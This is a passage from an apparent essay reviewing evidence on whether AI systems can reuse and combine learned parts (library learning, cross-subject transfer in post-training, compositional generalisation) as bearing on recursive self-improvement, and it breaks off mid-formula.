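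Modules can also appear even when goals don't change. If the model penalised the number of connections instead of a² + b², (1, 0) would have a lower penalty than (1/2, 1/2), because it uses one connection instead of two. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a similar effect in an experiment by Jeff Clune and colleagues, who evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel retina. Selecting for performance alone produced tangled networks that adapted slowly to new environments, while also selecting for fewer connections produced modular ones.

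Evolving toward past goals can also help a population reach new ones. *Facilitated Variation*, a study of similar simulations, describes genomes that evolve under switching goals as carrying information about earlier goals, so that small mutations often produce useful new behaviour. This is a form of near transfer, since it works only if the new goals are related to the old ones, for example by combining the same subgoals differently.

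### Programs that store their solutions

Unlike evolution, a computer program can be designed to store solutions for later use. An early example is the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004). It takes tasks in order, searches for a program that solves each one, and stores the programs that work. Later programs can call the stored ones or copy and edit parts of them.

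Schmidhuber used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and more than a billion for thirty. The solver gets no reward until the whole stack is in place, so it has no feedback on partial progress. According to Schmidhuber, AI planning programs of the time tended to fail beyond fifteen disks.

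A short procedure nevertheless solves the puzzle for any number of disks:

1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to its destination.
3. Move the other disks on top of it.

The first and third steps are the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the procedure can call itself. Each added disk about doubles the length of the solution that a search through sequences of moves has to find, while a search through programs has to find these three lines only once. Most practical problems don't contain exact smaller copies of themselves, so the puzzle is close to the best possible case for reuse.

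DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, looks for parts that different tasks have in common. It works in a cycle.

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks it has, starting with those that a neural network rates as most promising.
2. It compares the programs it has found and turns fragments that recur into new functions, if doing so makes the library and the programs shorter overall.
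3. It trains the neural network on the tasks it has solved and on new ones it makes up by running random programs, so that the network gets better at predicting which functions a task needs.

New functions can use earlier ones, so the library grows in layers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) cites DreamCoder as a system that learned complex text editing and drawing this way.

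A simplified example shows how much search such a library can save. Suppose a programming language has 10 instructions, and the solution to a task is a 12-instruction program that repeats one three-instruction routine four times. There are 10^12 programs of that length. If the solver already found the routine in an earlier task, which took at most 1,000 attempts, it can use the routine as an eleventh instruction. The solution is then only four instructions long, and there are 11^4, or 14,641, programs of that length. Even counting the attempts in the earlier task, the solver has about 64 million times fewer programs to try.

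But the library shortens the search less as it grows. If stored routines bring the number of available instructions to 1,000, there are 1,000^4 possible four-instruction programs. That is 10^12 again, so the library doesn't shorten the search at all, even though it contains the right part. If a neural network can narrow the choice to 20 likely instructions, the number of programs falls to 160,000. Reuse therefore depends on recognising which stored part a problem needs, and this gets harder as the solver learns more. Premise 3 of the decomposability argument, that reusing a part takes less work than finding it did, has to include the work of choosing the part.

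### Language models with a library

The experimenters who worked with circuits and digital organisms chose goals that share parts. Their results show that solved parts can make it possible to solve a problem that would otherwise be out of reach, but we can't infer from them how often problems elsewhere share parts. Libraries built by language models provide some evidence on this, because their developers tried them on existing collections of mathematics problems.

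*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes one such system, which translates proofs from ordinary language into a formal language that the program Isabelle can check. The system splits each proof into lemmas, or small intermediate results, and stores those it proves. It also rewrites stored lemmas to make them more useful and retrieves some of them when it attempts another problem. The paper reports that the growing library improved the model's results and that each part of the design was effective.

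In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for this reuse in LEGO-Prover's published logs. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, and the model received 1,233 of them for attempts that succeeded. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. When they searched only for lemma names, to allow for small changes, six appeared in two solutions.

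They also tested a version of LEGO-Prover that keeps a separate memory for each problem, so nothing learned on one can help with another. In two trials on twelve problems, it solved only one fewer problem than the original. The test was small, but it suggests that the system gained mainly from proposing lemmas for the problem at hand and retrying those that failed.

A second system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions and saves some of its functions in a library. It makes fifteen attempts at each question, five of which may use the library. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on 3,201 questions, they found only three correct solutions that reused a learned function. Two checked whether a number is prime, and one checked for a perfect square. They then replaced the five attempts that could use the library with attempts that could not. Accuracy rose in three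 of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and fell slightly in the fourth, geometry.

After reading the questions, they tentatively concluded that the questions are too varied for learned functions to help much, and that Python's standard libraries already contain the parts they share. The second reason is compatible with the decomposability argument. If people have already packaged the parts that recur most often, a system that starts with those packages has less to gain from building its own. A language model may also know how to test for a prime without looking anything up. It would then be reusing what it learned in training, but that reuse would not be included in a count of library functions.

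#### Partial reuse and the cost of an attempt

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues allowed for lemmas being adapted instead of copied. They measured what share of a lemma's text would have to be deleted or replaced for the rest to appear, in order, in a finished proof. By this measure, the lemmas that LEGO-Prover retrieved for a problem resembled parts of that problem's proof more closely than the other lemmas the system had written, so the model did use them. But they were no more likely than the others to resemble parts of two different proofs, so each was useful for only one problem.

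Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that has no library and prompts the model for the whole formal proof. Based on cost, they estimated that a LEGO-Prover attempt uses about 6 times as much computing as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, or 14 times with the model o3-mini. The table gives the share of problems each method solved, averaged over three trials.

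| Model and share of the test set | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

The library seems to help the two stronger models when the methods get equal attempts, but that advantage disappears when they get equal computing. The 15.3% for o3-mini doesn't establish that the library does harm, because the figures for that model come from only about two dozen problems. Extra computing may also explain the results of DynaSaur, another library system, which did very well on tests of AI assistants although its developers found little direct reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues knew of no earlier study of language-model libraries that gave the methods equal computing.

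These results count against the systems tested, but they have at least three possible explanations. The problems may share few parts, the models may be unable to write lemmas general enough to reuse, or they may be unable to recognise when an old lemma applies. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the inability to write general lemmas is important, because language models have done well with libraries that people wrote for them. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the much more capable models that now exist may not have this problem. But if the problems share few parts, a better model would not change that.

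Problems generated from a known library, which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose as a diagnostic test, could separate these explanations. The experimenter knows that parts recur in these problems, so if a system never reuses anything, the reason must be a flaw in the system. Giving it the correct library would then show whether it fails to write general parts or to recognise where they apply. Learning how common shared parts are in ordinary work would also require testing on problems that nobody selected for the purpose. One could give a capable system a library built from half of them and measure how much computing it saves on the other half, after subtracting the computing used to build and search the library.

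## Experiments that train language models on one subject and test them on others

A language model can also reuse what it has learned without storing it in a library. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, and the model uses the same weights for every subject. Researchers test for this kind of reuse by training a model on one subject, usually mathematics, and measuring whether it gets better at others. The model should improve at other subjects if subjects share many of their parts, as premise 2 of the decomposability argument requires.

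### Two ways to train a model

The experiments start from a base model, which has already learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and test the effect of further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and gets a reward for good ones.

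When a program can check the answer, as in competition mathematics, the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem (eight in their experiments).
2. A program checks each solution and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
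3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward.
4. Training makes solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If two solutions out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts about 92% of the time. In this simple form, the model learns only from problems it already sometimes solves.

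### Ruling out other explanations

The experimenter trains a base model on one subject and tests it, before and after, on subjects left out of the training. Scores on those subjects can rise for reasons other than shared parts. For example, a model may solve a problem but fail to put its answer where the grading program looks for it, and training on mathematics can correct that formatting error in every subject at once.

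Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, checked how much of the gain from mathematics training came from better formatting in Qwen3-4B-Base, an open Alibaba model with four billion weights. Training raised the model's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 71.6% to 79.8%. Answers with sound reasoning in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.6%, while answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, so better formatting accounts for only about 1 of the 8 points gained.

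In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the larger Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and found that its score on CoQA, a test of questions about short passages, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%. The test compares the model's words with a short reference answer, so a model that learns to answer briefly will score much higher. That may explain much of the gain, since training on competition mathematics probably didn't teach the model to read.

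The model may also have been trained on the test questions, since its training text comes largely from the internet. Newly written questions avoid this problem. Yin and colleagues included the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition held after Qwen3's release, but their main results average it with the 2024 and 2025 editions. Even with new questions, the base model has already been trained on text about nearly every subject. "Held out" means only that post-training left the subject out, so the experiments test whether extra mathematics training helps a model that has already learned some physics.

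### Skills that several subjects need

The clearest gains outside mathematics come from training a model to use a tool. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights only on mathematics, and let it write and run Python programs while it worked.

| Test | Before training, no tool | Before training, with tool | After training, with tool |
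|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 36.7% |
| Questions that require theorems (TheoremQA) | 41.4% | 35.2% | 50.3% |
| Questions from many subjects (WebInstruct) | 60.4% | 52.3% | 73.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.4% | 28.5% | 35.6% |

The tool made the model worse until the model learned to use it. Early in training, most of its attempts to run a program broke the required format, but by the end practically none did. Chen and colleagues also trained versions that each lacked one of three features: a standard way to submit answers, a two-part reward for correctness and format, and a prompt template. These versions scored between 60.2% and 64.9% on WebInstruct, at most 4.5 points above the 60.4% scored by the model with neither training nor tool. Most of the gain on that test therefore depended on how the model was set up to use the tool, and solving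 mathematics problems was not enough to produce it.

This is still transfer, and it fits the decomposability argument well. Python is a ready-made part that is as useful for a chemistry calculation as for algebra, and a model that learns to use it on one subject can use it on another. But people built that part, and the gain was smallest, at about 3 points, on GPQA, which involves less calculation than the other tests.

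Picking the right solution out of several is another skill useful in more than one subject. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics and another on programming. They showed each copy several solutions to each problem and rewarded it for choosing a correct one. The table shows how many points each copy gained over the original model when both chose among solutions from a model of the same size.

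| Training subject | Gain in mathematics (average of three contests) | Gain in programming |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| Programming | 4.7 | 2.1 |

Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that mathematics training transfers better than programming training, but this depends on how transfer is measured. Their conclusion holds when gains are compared with those from training on the tested subject itself. Mathematics training raised programming scores about four-fifths as much as programming training did, while programming training raised mathematics scores only about a third as much as mathematics training did. The four-fifths figure is rough because programming scores varied by nearly a point between runs. Measured in points, programming training transferred more, since it raised mathematics scores by more than mathematics training raised programming scores.

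### The same mathematics, two different results

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with the same reinforcement learning method. The table shows each model's scores before and after training, in percent.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
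| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

On eight of the fourteen tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. A few of these changes were under a point, but others were large. If mathematics and planning share parts in any simple sense, learning more mathematics should not make Gemma worse at planning.

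However, Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, but Qwen had no such training, so it could gain more from learning how to answer questions at all. Gemma also learned much less mathematics, so it had less to transfer. The comparison shows that results from one model are a poor guide to another, but we can't tell from it which difference mattered.

Cheng and colleagues explain such results with a simplified model in which an AI system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics reinforces the strategies that solve mathematics problems, and the system then also favours them on other problems it treats as similar. In this model, the same training can help one system and harm another, depending on how often each used the various strategies before. Suppose a planning problem can be solved by listing all cases or working backwards, but not by algebra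 or guessing. Mathematics training leaves the system with only algebra and listing cases, in their original proportions. The system no longer guesses, but it also no longer works backwards, which would have solved the problem.

| | Algebra | Listing cases | Working backwards | Guessing | Picks a strategy that works, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 75% |
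| System B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 70% | 50% |

System A improves because it stops guessing, and system B gets worse because it loses its best strategy, but neither learns a new strategy. This explanation fits the scores, but Cheng and colleagues did not show that it accounts for the particular drops in Gemma's scores.

A second version of the Qwen experiment gives the decomposability argument more support. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics problems and kept the number of training steps the same. The score on AIME 2024 was 46.2%, compared with 33.1% for mathematics alone, and the scores on their three other mathematics tests were higher too. So programming practice seems to have helped with mathematics. Repeating both runs several times would show how much of the difference is luck.

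### Imitating solutions narrows a model more

Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics can raise mathematics scores more than reinforcement learning does, but it can also lower scores on some other tests more. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to imitate 40,000 solutions by a larger Qwen model, it scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, and its GPQA score rose from 42.4% to 56.1%. But its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, and it scored zero on two other tests. The zeros suggest that the trained model no longer gave answers the grader could read, since a model that had only forgotten some facts would still get some questions right.

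Huan and colleagues compared the two methods in 2025 and, according to Cheng and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred more broadly and preserved other abilities better. Another 2025 paper, *Breaking Barriers*, examined more generally whether gains from reinforcement learning extend to subjects outside the training data. As Chen and colleagues point out, neither study let the models use tools, so a model could not improve in other subjects by learning to run programs.

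*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) breaks overall scores down by testing five skills separately: calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Models that learned mathematics by reinforcement kept a fairly even mix of these skills, while those that learned by imitation often gained sharply in one skill and fell below the base model in others. One such model, with four billion weights, roughly tripled its score for finding errors but got worse at listing cases and simulation.

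Neither method helped much with tasks outside reasoning, such as listing the features of an awards programme for a web page. The skills transferred weakly even though they had the same names in both settings, such as "listing". A skill can therefore seem to recur across subjects because people use the same words for it, even though the model needs to learn different things to use it in each subject.

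Bai and colleagues also measured how much training had changed the weights of the 14-billion-weight models. Both methods had changed about 98% of the weights, by similar amounts, so imitation doesn't narrow a model simply by changing it more.

### Mathematics gains without mathematics questions

On-policy distillation combines features of both methods. A student model writes its own solutions, and a teacher model rates them piece by piece. Training makes the student more likely to write the pieces that the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did, and less likely to write the rest, whether or not the answer is right.

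Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, used this method to train student models on questions about programming or science. The students came close to their teachers' level in mathematics, including on problems in Chinese and on long problems that combined several shorter ones. Training on questions about following instructions also improved the students' mathematics.

The students got their ability from teachers that were already good at mathematics, not from solving other problems, so this is not the strong far transfer it looks like. The questions only gave the students something to write while the teachers corrected it. Four results support this reading.

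- **The difficulty of the questions hardly mattered.** Students learned about equally well from mathematics problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts and from problems it had failed in all four.
- **The teacher could also make the student worse.** One teacher was good at mathematics but weaker than its student at science. The student's science score fell below its starting point, whether it trained on questions about mathematics or about science.
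- **The student learned best from a close relative.** A teacher that developers had made from the same base model as the student was more effective than a stronger teacher with a different origin.
- **More mathematics questions could mean worse mathematics.** Li and colleagues gave one student an unrelated teacher for mathematics and a related one for science and instructions. The related teacher was also very good at mathematics. As the share of mathematics questions grew, the student's mathematics got worse, because it spent less time with the teacher it learned from best.

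The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much programming and mathematics have in common. It does show that one AI system's ability can be transferred to a related system using few resources, which could be useful in a self-improvement loop where each system derives from the last. But the students only approached their teachers' level, so further improvement would still require a better teacher.

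### Conversation and checkable answers

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply to a request for advice, have no answer that a program can check. Developers usually train for these with a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score whole responses. These tasks usually differ from checkable ones in both the questions and the source of the reward, so earlier comparisons could not separate the effects of the two. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 questions.

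| Training questions | Source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Transfer seems to run mostly from conversation to mathematics and programming. Conversation training brought nearly the whole gain in those two subjects, while mathematics training brought less than half of the gain in conversation. Longer replies don't fully explain the gap in conversation, because the model with conversation training still did better, by 77.0% to 62.8%, on a second conversation test that corrects for length and layout.

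Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognise correct reasoning. If so, it works partly like Li's teachers, and some of the gain in mathematics came from knowledge already in the reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the answer checker contains no information about programming, yet mathematics training still raised the programming score by 24 points.

A simpler explanation is that the base model could already do much of this mathematics and programming, and almost any sensible reinforcement learning made it do so more reliably. The table supports this, since three very different kinds of training ended within two points of each other in both subjects. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 questions were enough for most of the gain in subjects with checkable answers, while conversation kept improving with more data. Training on mathematics questions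 had a clear advantage only on the hardest problems. It raised the average score over three years of the AIME from 7.7% to 14.3%, while training on conversation raised it to 11.7%. That 2.6-point difference is more likely to reflect something specifically mathematical than the gain that all the runs share.

### Drawing out old abilities or learning new ones

To find out whether an ability was there before training, researchers let the base model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in N tries is

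1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once is 47% in 64 tries and more than 99.9% in 1,024. A problem that the base model never solves in a thousand tries is therefore probably beyond it. If the model solves the problem occasionally, training could bring out an ability it already has.

By this test, the model has a lot of existing ability for training to draw out. Before any training, Cheng's Qwen model solved 16% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single try, but 90% within 1,024 tries. After mathematics training, it solved 33% on a single try and 83% within 1,024. It had become more reliable but seemed to have lost the ability to solve some problems, a pattern that Yue and colleagues reported in 2025. But the exam has only thirty problems, so the loss is just two problems. On the 2025 exam, the same training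 increased the number solved within 1,024 tries from 23 to 25.

A model given many tries can also find the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one about 99% of the time. Success after many tries is therefore weak evidence of ability unless the reasoning is also checked. Cheng and colleagues note that checking the reasoning can change the comparison.

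Some results are harder to explain as training drawing out abilities the model already had. Training Qwen on mathematics raised the share of BoxNet puzzles it solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%, although BoxNet was not in the training data. Lin and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, solved 32.5% of one set of mathematics problems within 64 tries before training and 34.3% on a single try afterwards. But neither result rules out the possibility that the base model could already find the solutions, only very rarely. Extra tries would also help little if the base model kept writing its answers in an unreadable format.

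Cheng and colleagues looked at the methods as well as the answers. They collected sixteen solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after mathematics training, and had another AI model group them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a method that appeared in none of the base model's sixteen solutions to the same question. Those methods were not necessarily new to the model, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time will be absent from all sixteen solutions 44% of the time.

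On one programming problem, for instance, the trained model often used binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The base model never used it in sixteen attempts at that problem, but did use it on a different one. Training had made the model apply a method it could already use to a problem where it had not used it before.

Drawing out abilities a model already has still helps the decomposability argument, because reuse depends on recognising which part a problem needs, and this training seems to improve that recognition. But it doesn't give the model new parts. If each round of self-improvement only drew out existing abilities, the gains would shrink as the model approached the limit of what it could already do with many tries.

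An experiment could separate the two explanations by teaching a model something that it cannot have learned from its documents.

1. Invent a method, and confirm that the base model fails in thousands of tries on problems that need it, whatever format it uses for the answer.
2. Train one copy of the model on mathematics problems that need the method, and another copy on equally hard ones that do not.
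3. Test both copies on problems in another subject, some of which need the method.

If only the first copy solves the problems that need the method, it has transferred something new. If both copies improve equally on problems that don't need it, the method didn't cause that gain, and the more likely explanation is that training drew out abilities the model already had. The first copy would need some worked examples first, because it can't learn through reinforcement learning from a problem it never solves. Using an invented method alone in a new subject would be easier than chaining it with other skills in a longer task.

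### What small models can reveal about large ones

The largest model trained in these experiments has 32 billion weights, and most have far fewer. Each run by Yin and colleagues took about three hours on eight graphics processors. Developers of the most capable systems use vastly more computing power and train on many subjects at once, so nobody can tell from these systems' scores which training improved which skills. Small open models are useful because researchers can control what the models learn.

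These experiments can show that an effect is possible, such as mathematics training sometimes harming other abilities, and which checks a claim of transfer has to pass. They are much less useful for predicting how large the effect will be in a more capable system. Mathematics training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma, which are similar in size. Cheng and colleagues used Qwen's first 200 training steps to predict its later scores in runs that continued to step 350. Their predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable in programming and planning. If the effect on other subjects is hard to predict within one run, predicting it for a different and much larger model is guesswork.

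The experiments are also less independent than their number suggests. Nearly all used Qwen models or models that other developers had built from them, so an oddity in Qwen's original training could recur across the papers and look like a general fact about language models. Bai and colleagues also tested 14-billion-weight models that Huan and colleagues had trained, and Cheng and colleagues used problems from the same group.

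Results from small models may exaggerate transfer, because small models start with more bad habits that any training would correct, or understate it, because a larger model could have learned more general versions of the same skills. Chen and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence that transfer does not shrink as models grow from seven billion to 32 billion weights. On their three tests outside pure mathematics, the average gain over the untrained model without a tool was 8.5 points at the smaller size and 10.2 points at the larger.

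A developer of a leading system could test this directly by leaving one subject out of post-training, using the freed computing power to train on the other subjects, and comparing the resulting model with the normal version. For recursive self-improvement, the most informative subject to leave out would be AI research.

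## Experiments on combining learned skills into longer tasks

A model may be able to do every step of a task but still fail at the whole task. The decomposability argument holds only if this is uncommon, because premise 4 requires that combining parts takes no more work than reusing them saves. Experimenters can test this by choosing tasks with known parts, checking that a model can do each part, and then giving it the whole task.

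### Two facts that a model knows separately

In 2022, Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions that required combining two facts. The models often answered correctly about each fact separately but still got the combined question wrong, which the researchers called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples where a model can get from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but not directly from x to g(f(x)). For example, f could map a book to its author, and g could map an author to their birth year. If a model gets both steps right for 80 books out of 100, but names the birth year of the book's author for only 50 of those 80, the gap is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Tests of newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, found that the gap persists.

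*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represented longer calculations, such as multiplying whole numbers, as graphs of smaller ones and found that accuracy can fall as the graphs become more complex.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them build on intermediate results. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 model could not do even four simple steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. The early failures therefore came partly from making models do several steps without writing anything down.

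### Practice with parts and practice with pairs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, separated knowing individual skills from knowing how to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or sorting the characters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in two stages.

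1. The model learned what each function does on its own. Its training examples left out the definitions, so it had to remember them.
2. Different copies of the model practised either single functions or pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), using only some of the 25 functions. The tests used the others.

The table shows how often each copy predicted the right output for new combinations.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
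|---|---|---|
| Single functions, reinforcement learning | under 25% | near 0% |
| Pairs, imitating its own correct solutions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Pairs, reinforcement learning | 64% | 27% |

The copy in the first row got about 90% of single functions right. If applying two functions in a row added no difficulty, it should have solved about 81% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues had another AI model sort its answers to three-function problems. More than half ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated this error, and most of the remaining mistakes were in the individual functions.

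Practice with pairs also helped with longer chains, but the benefit shrank as the chains grew. The model solved about 15% of problems with four functions, up from 1%. Its score of 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% on three functions if errors were independent. The actual score was 27%, so longer chains had some extra difficulty, perhaps because several of the functions make the string longer.

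The result also bears on whether reinforcement learning only draws out what a model can already do. On problems with five functions, the model that had practised on pairs led the original by 4 percentage points with one try per problem, and by about 25 points with 1,024 tries. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the lead should have shrunk with more tries.

#### Does skill at combining transfer?

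Yuan and colleagues then tested the model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. The model had already learned the basic skills for Countdown, but all its reinforcement learning was on strings. On puzzles with three numbers, it scored 17% without any reinforcement learning, about 20% after practice with single string functions, and 35% after practice that included pairs of functions. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

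This is one of the better pieces of evidence for the decomposability argument. Skill at combining seems to be a reusable part itself, and the 20% score shows that not just any reinforcement learning produces the gain. But the experiment tested only one transfer between two artificial tasks, and the score was only about 6% with four numbers.

A problem's structure also affects its difficulty, separately from its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) sorted Countdown solutions by how their operations nest. An expression such as (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, because it joins two pieces of equal size, while a − (b × (c + d)) nests its other operations on the right. Models mastered shallow balanced expressions first and remained unreliable on those nested to the right. But they reused smaller pieces in structures they had not trained on, so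 they had learned more than how to write longer answers.

### Harder versions, combinations and new approaches

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much less combining of learned skills in mathematics. They generated problems from 40 templates and distinguished three ways a test can go beyond the training.

- **A harder version.** The model practises counting rectangles inside an octagon and then has to count them inside a twelve-sided figure.
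- **A combination.** It practises finding the greatest common factor of two numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **A new approach.** The problem looks familiar, but the practised method fails or takes far too long.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. The model improved most on tests that used harder versions of the problems it had practised, though the gains were uneven. In one family of logic puzzles, its score rose by 61 points at the practised difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles, while in geometry it rose by 31 and 8 points. For greatest common factors, the model scored only 3% on the fifth level of difficulty even after practising on the four easiest.

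In the combination tests, training often raised scores on each separate skill above 69%, but scores on most combinations rose by only a few points. The combination of common factors and polynomial roots didn't improve. Scores on problems that needed a new approach mostly stayed near zero, and training could lower them. On one kind of matrix problem, the model scored 70% on the unusual versions before training, and practice with the standard method lowered this by 30 points.

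Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA found so little combining of skills because its training never rewarded it. But the two studies also test different kinds of combination. In Yuan and colleagues' string task, the model applies one function and then the next. OMEGA left out problems that a model could solve by using its two skills one after the other, so its model also had to work out how the skills fit together. This is closer to what critics of the decomposability argument mean when they say that parts interact.

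#### What later experiments add

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of practice directly. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct practised single operations on lists and other data structures, such as inserting a number. Another practised whole sequences of operations. They tested both on three structures:

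1. a chain that repeats one operation
2. a chain that switches between inserting and deleting
3. a calculation that splits into branches and merges the results

Practising single operations did little to improve performance on whole sequences. Practising whole sequences worked better, and it also preserved or improved performance on the single operations. The difference was largest on branching calculations, where practising single operations hardly helped and accuracy soon fell to almost zero as the problems got longer. The model that practised whole tasks did much better, but its accuracy also fell sharply.

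The comparison favours training on whole tasks in one respect: both copies trained for the same number of steps, but a problem with ten operations gives a model more practice than a problem with one. The extra practice can't explain the branching result, because every copy already did the single operations there almost perfectly. The first copy lacked practice in keeping intermediate results and combining them.

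How well skills combine also depends on the field. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models write programs that simulate scenes with features such as a moving box or gravity. After reinforcement learning, they scored 60% to 70% on combinations of features they had not seen together, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. The paper attributes the success to programmers being able to merge modules without inventing new steps of reasoning. People designed programming languages to allow this, so programming may be an unusually favourable case.

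Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates the ability to combine skills. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) used a model whose entire earlier training was known, and found that reinforcement learning let it solve problems that it had rarely solved beforehand, even when given many more tries. In contrast, *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) found that a model learned to combine skills by training on a handful of worked examples that could not be solved without combining skills. Reinforcement learning did not extend this ability to deeper combinations.

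In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic problems of two to five steps by working forwards, backwards or both, then used reinforcement learning to train them on problems of six to nine steps. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% accuracy. The model that knew both learned which one to use for each problem and reached at least 95%. Training on the longer problems also made the existing methods more reliable, but it produced no new ones.

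In most of these experiments, the models that learned to combine skills had trained on some combinations, either as worked solutions or as practice problems. Being able to solve the parts separately was rarely enough. For the decomposability argument, this means that the effort of combining includes the effort of learning to combine. That added effort is small if the skill carries over to other fields and large if each field needs its own practice.

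### Small errors over many steps

A model that knows how to combine its skills can still make a mistake at any step. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't correct mistakes, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t. The number of steps H that it can complete with probability s is therefore

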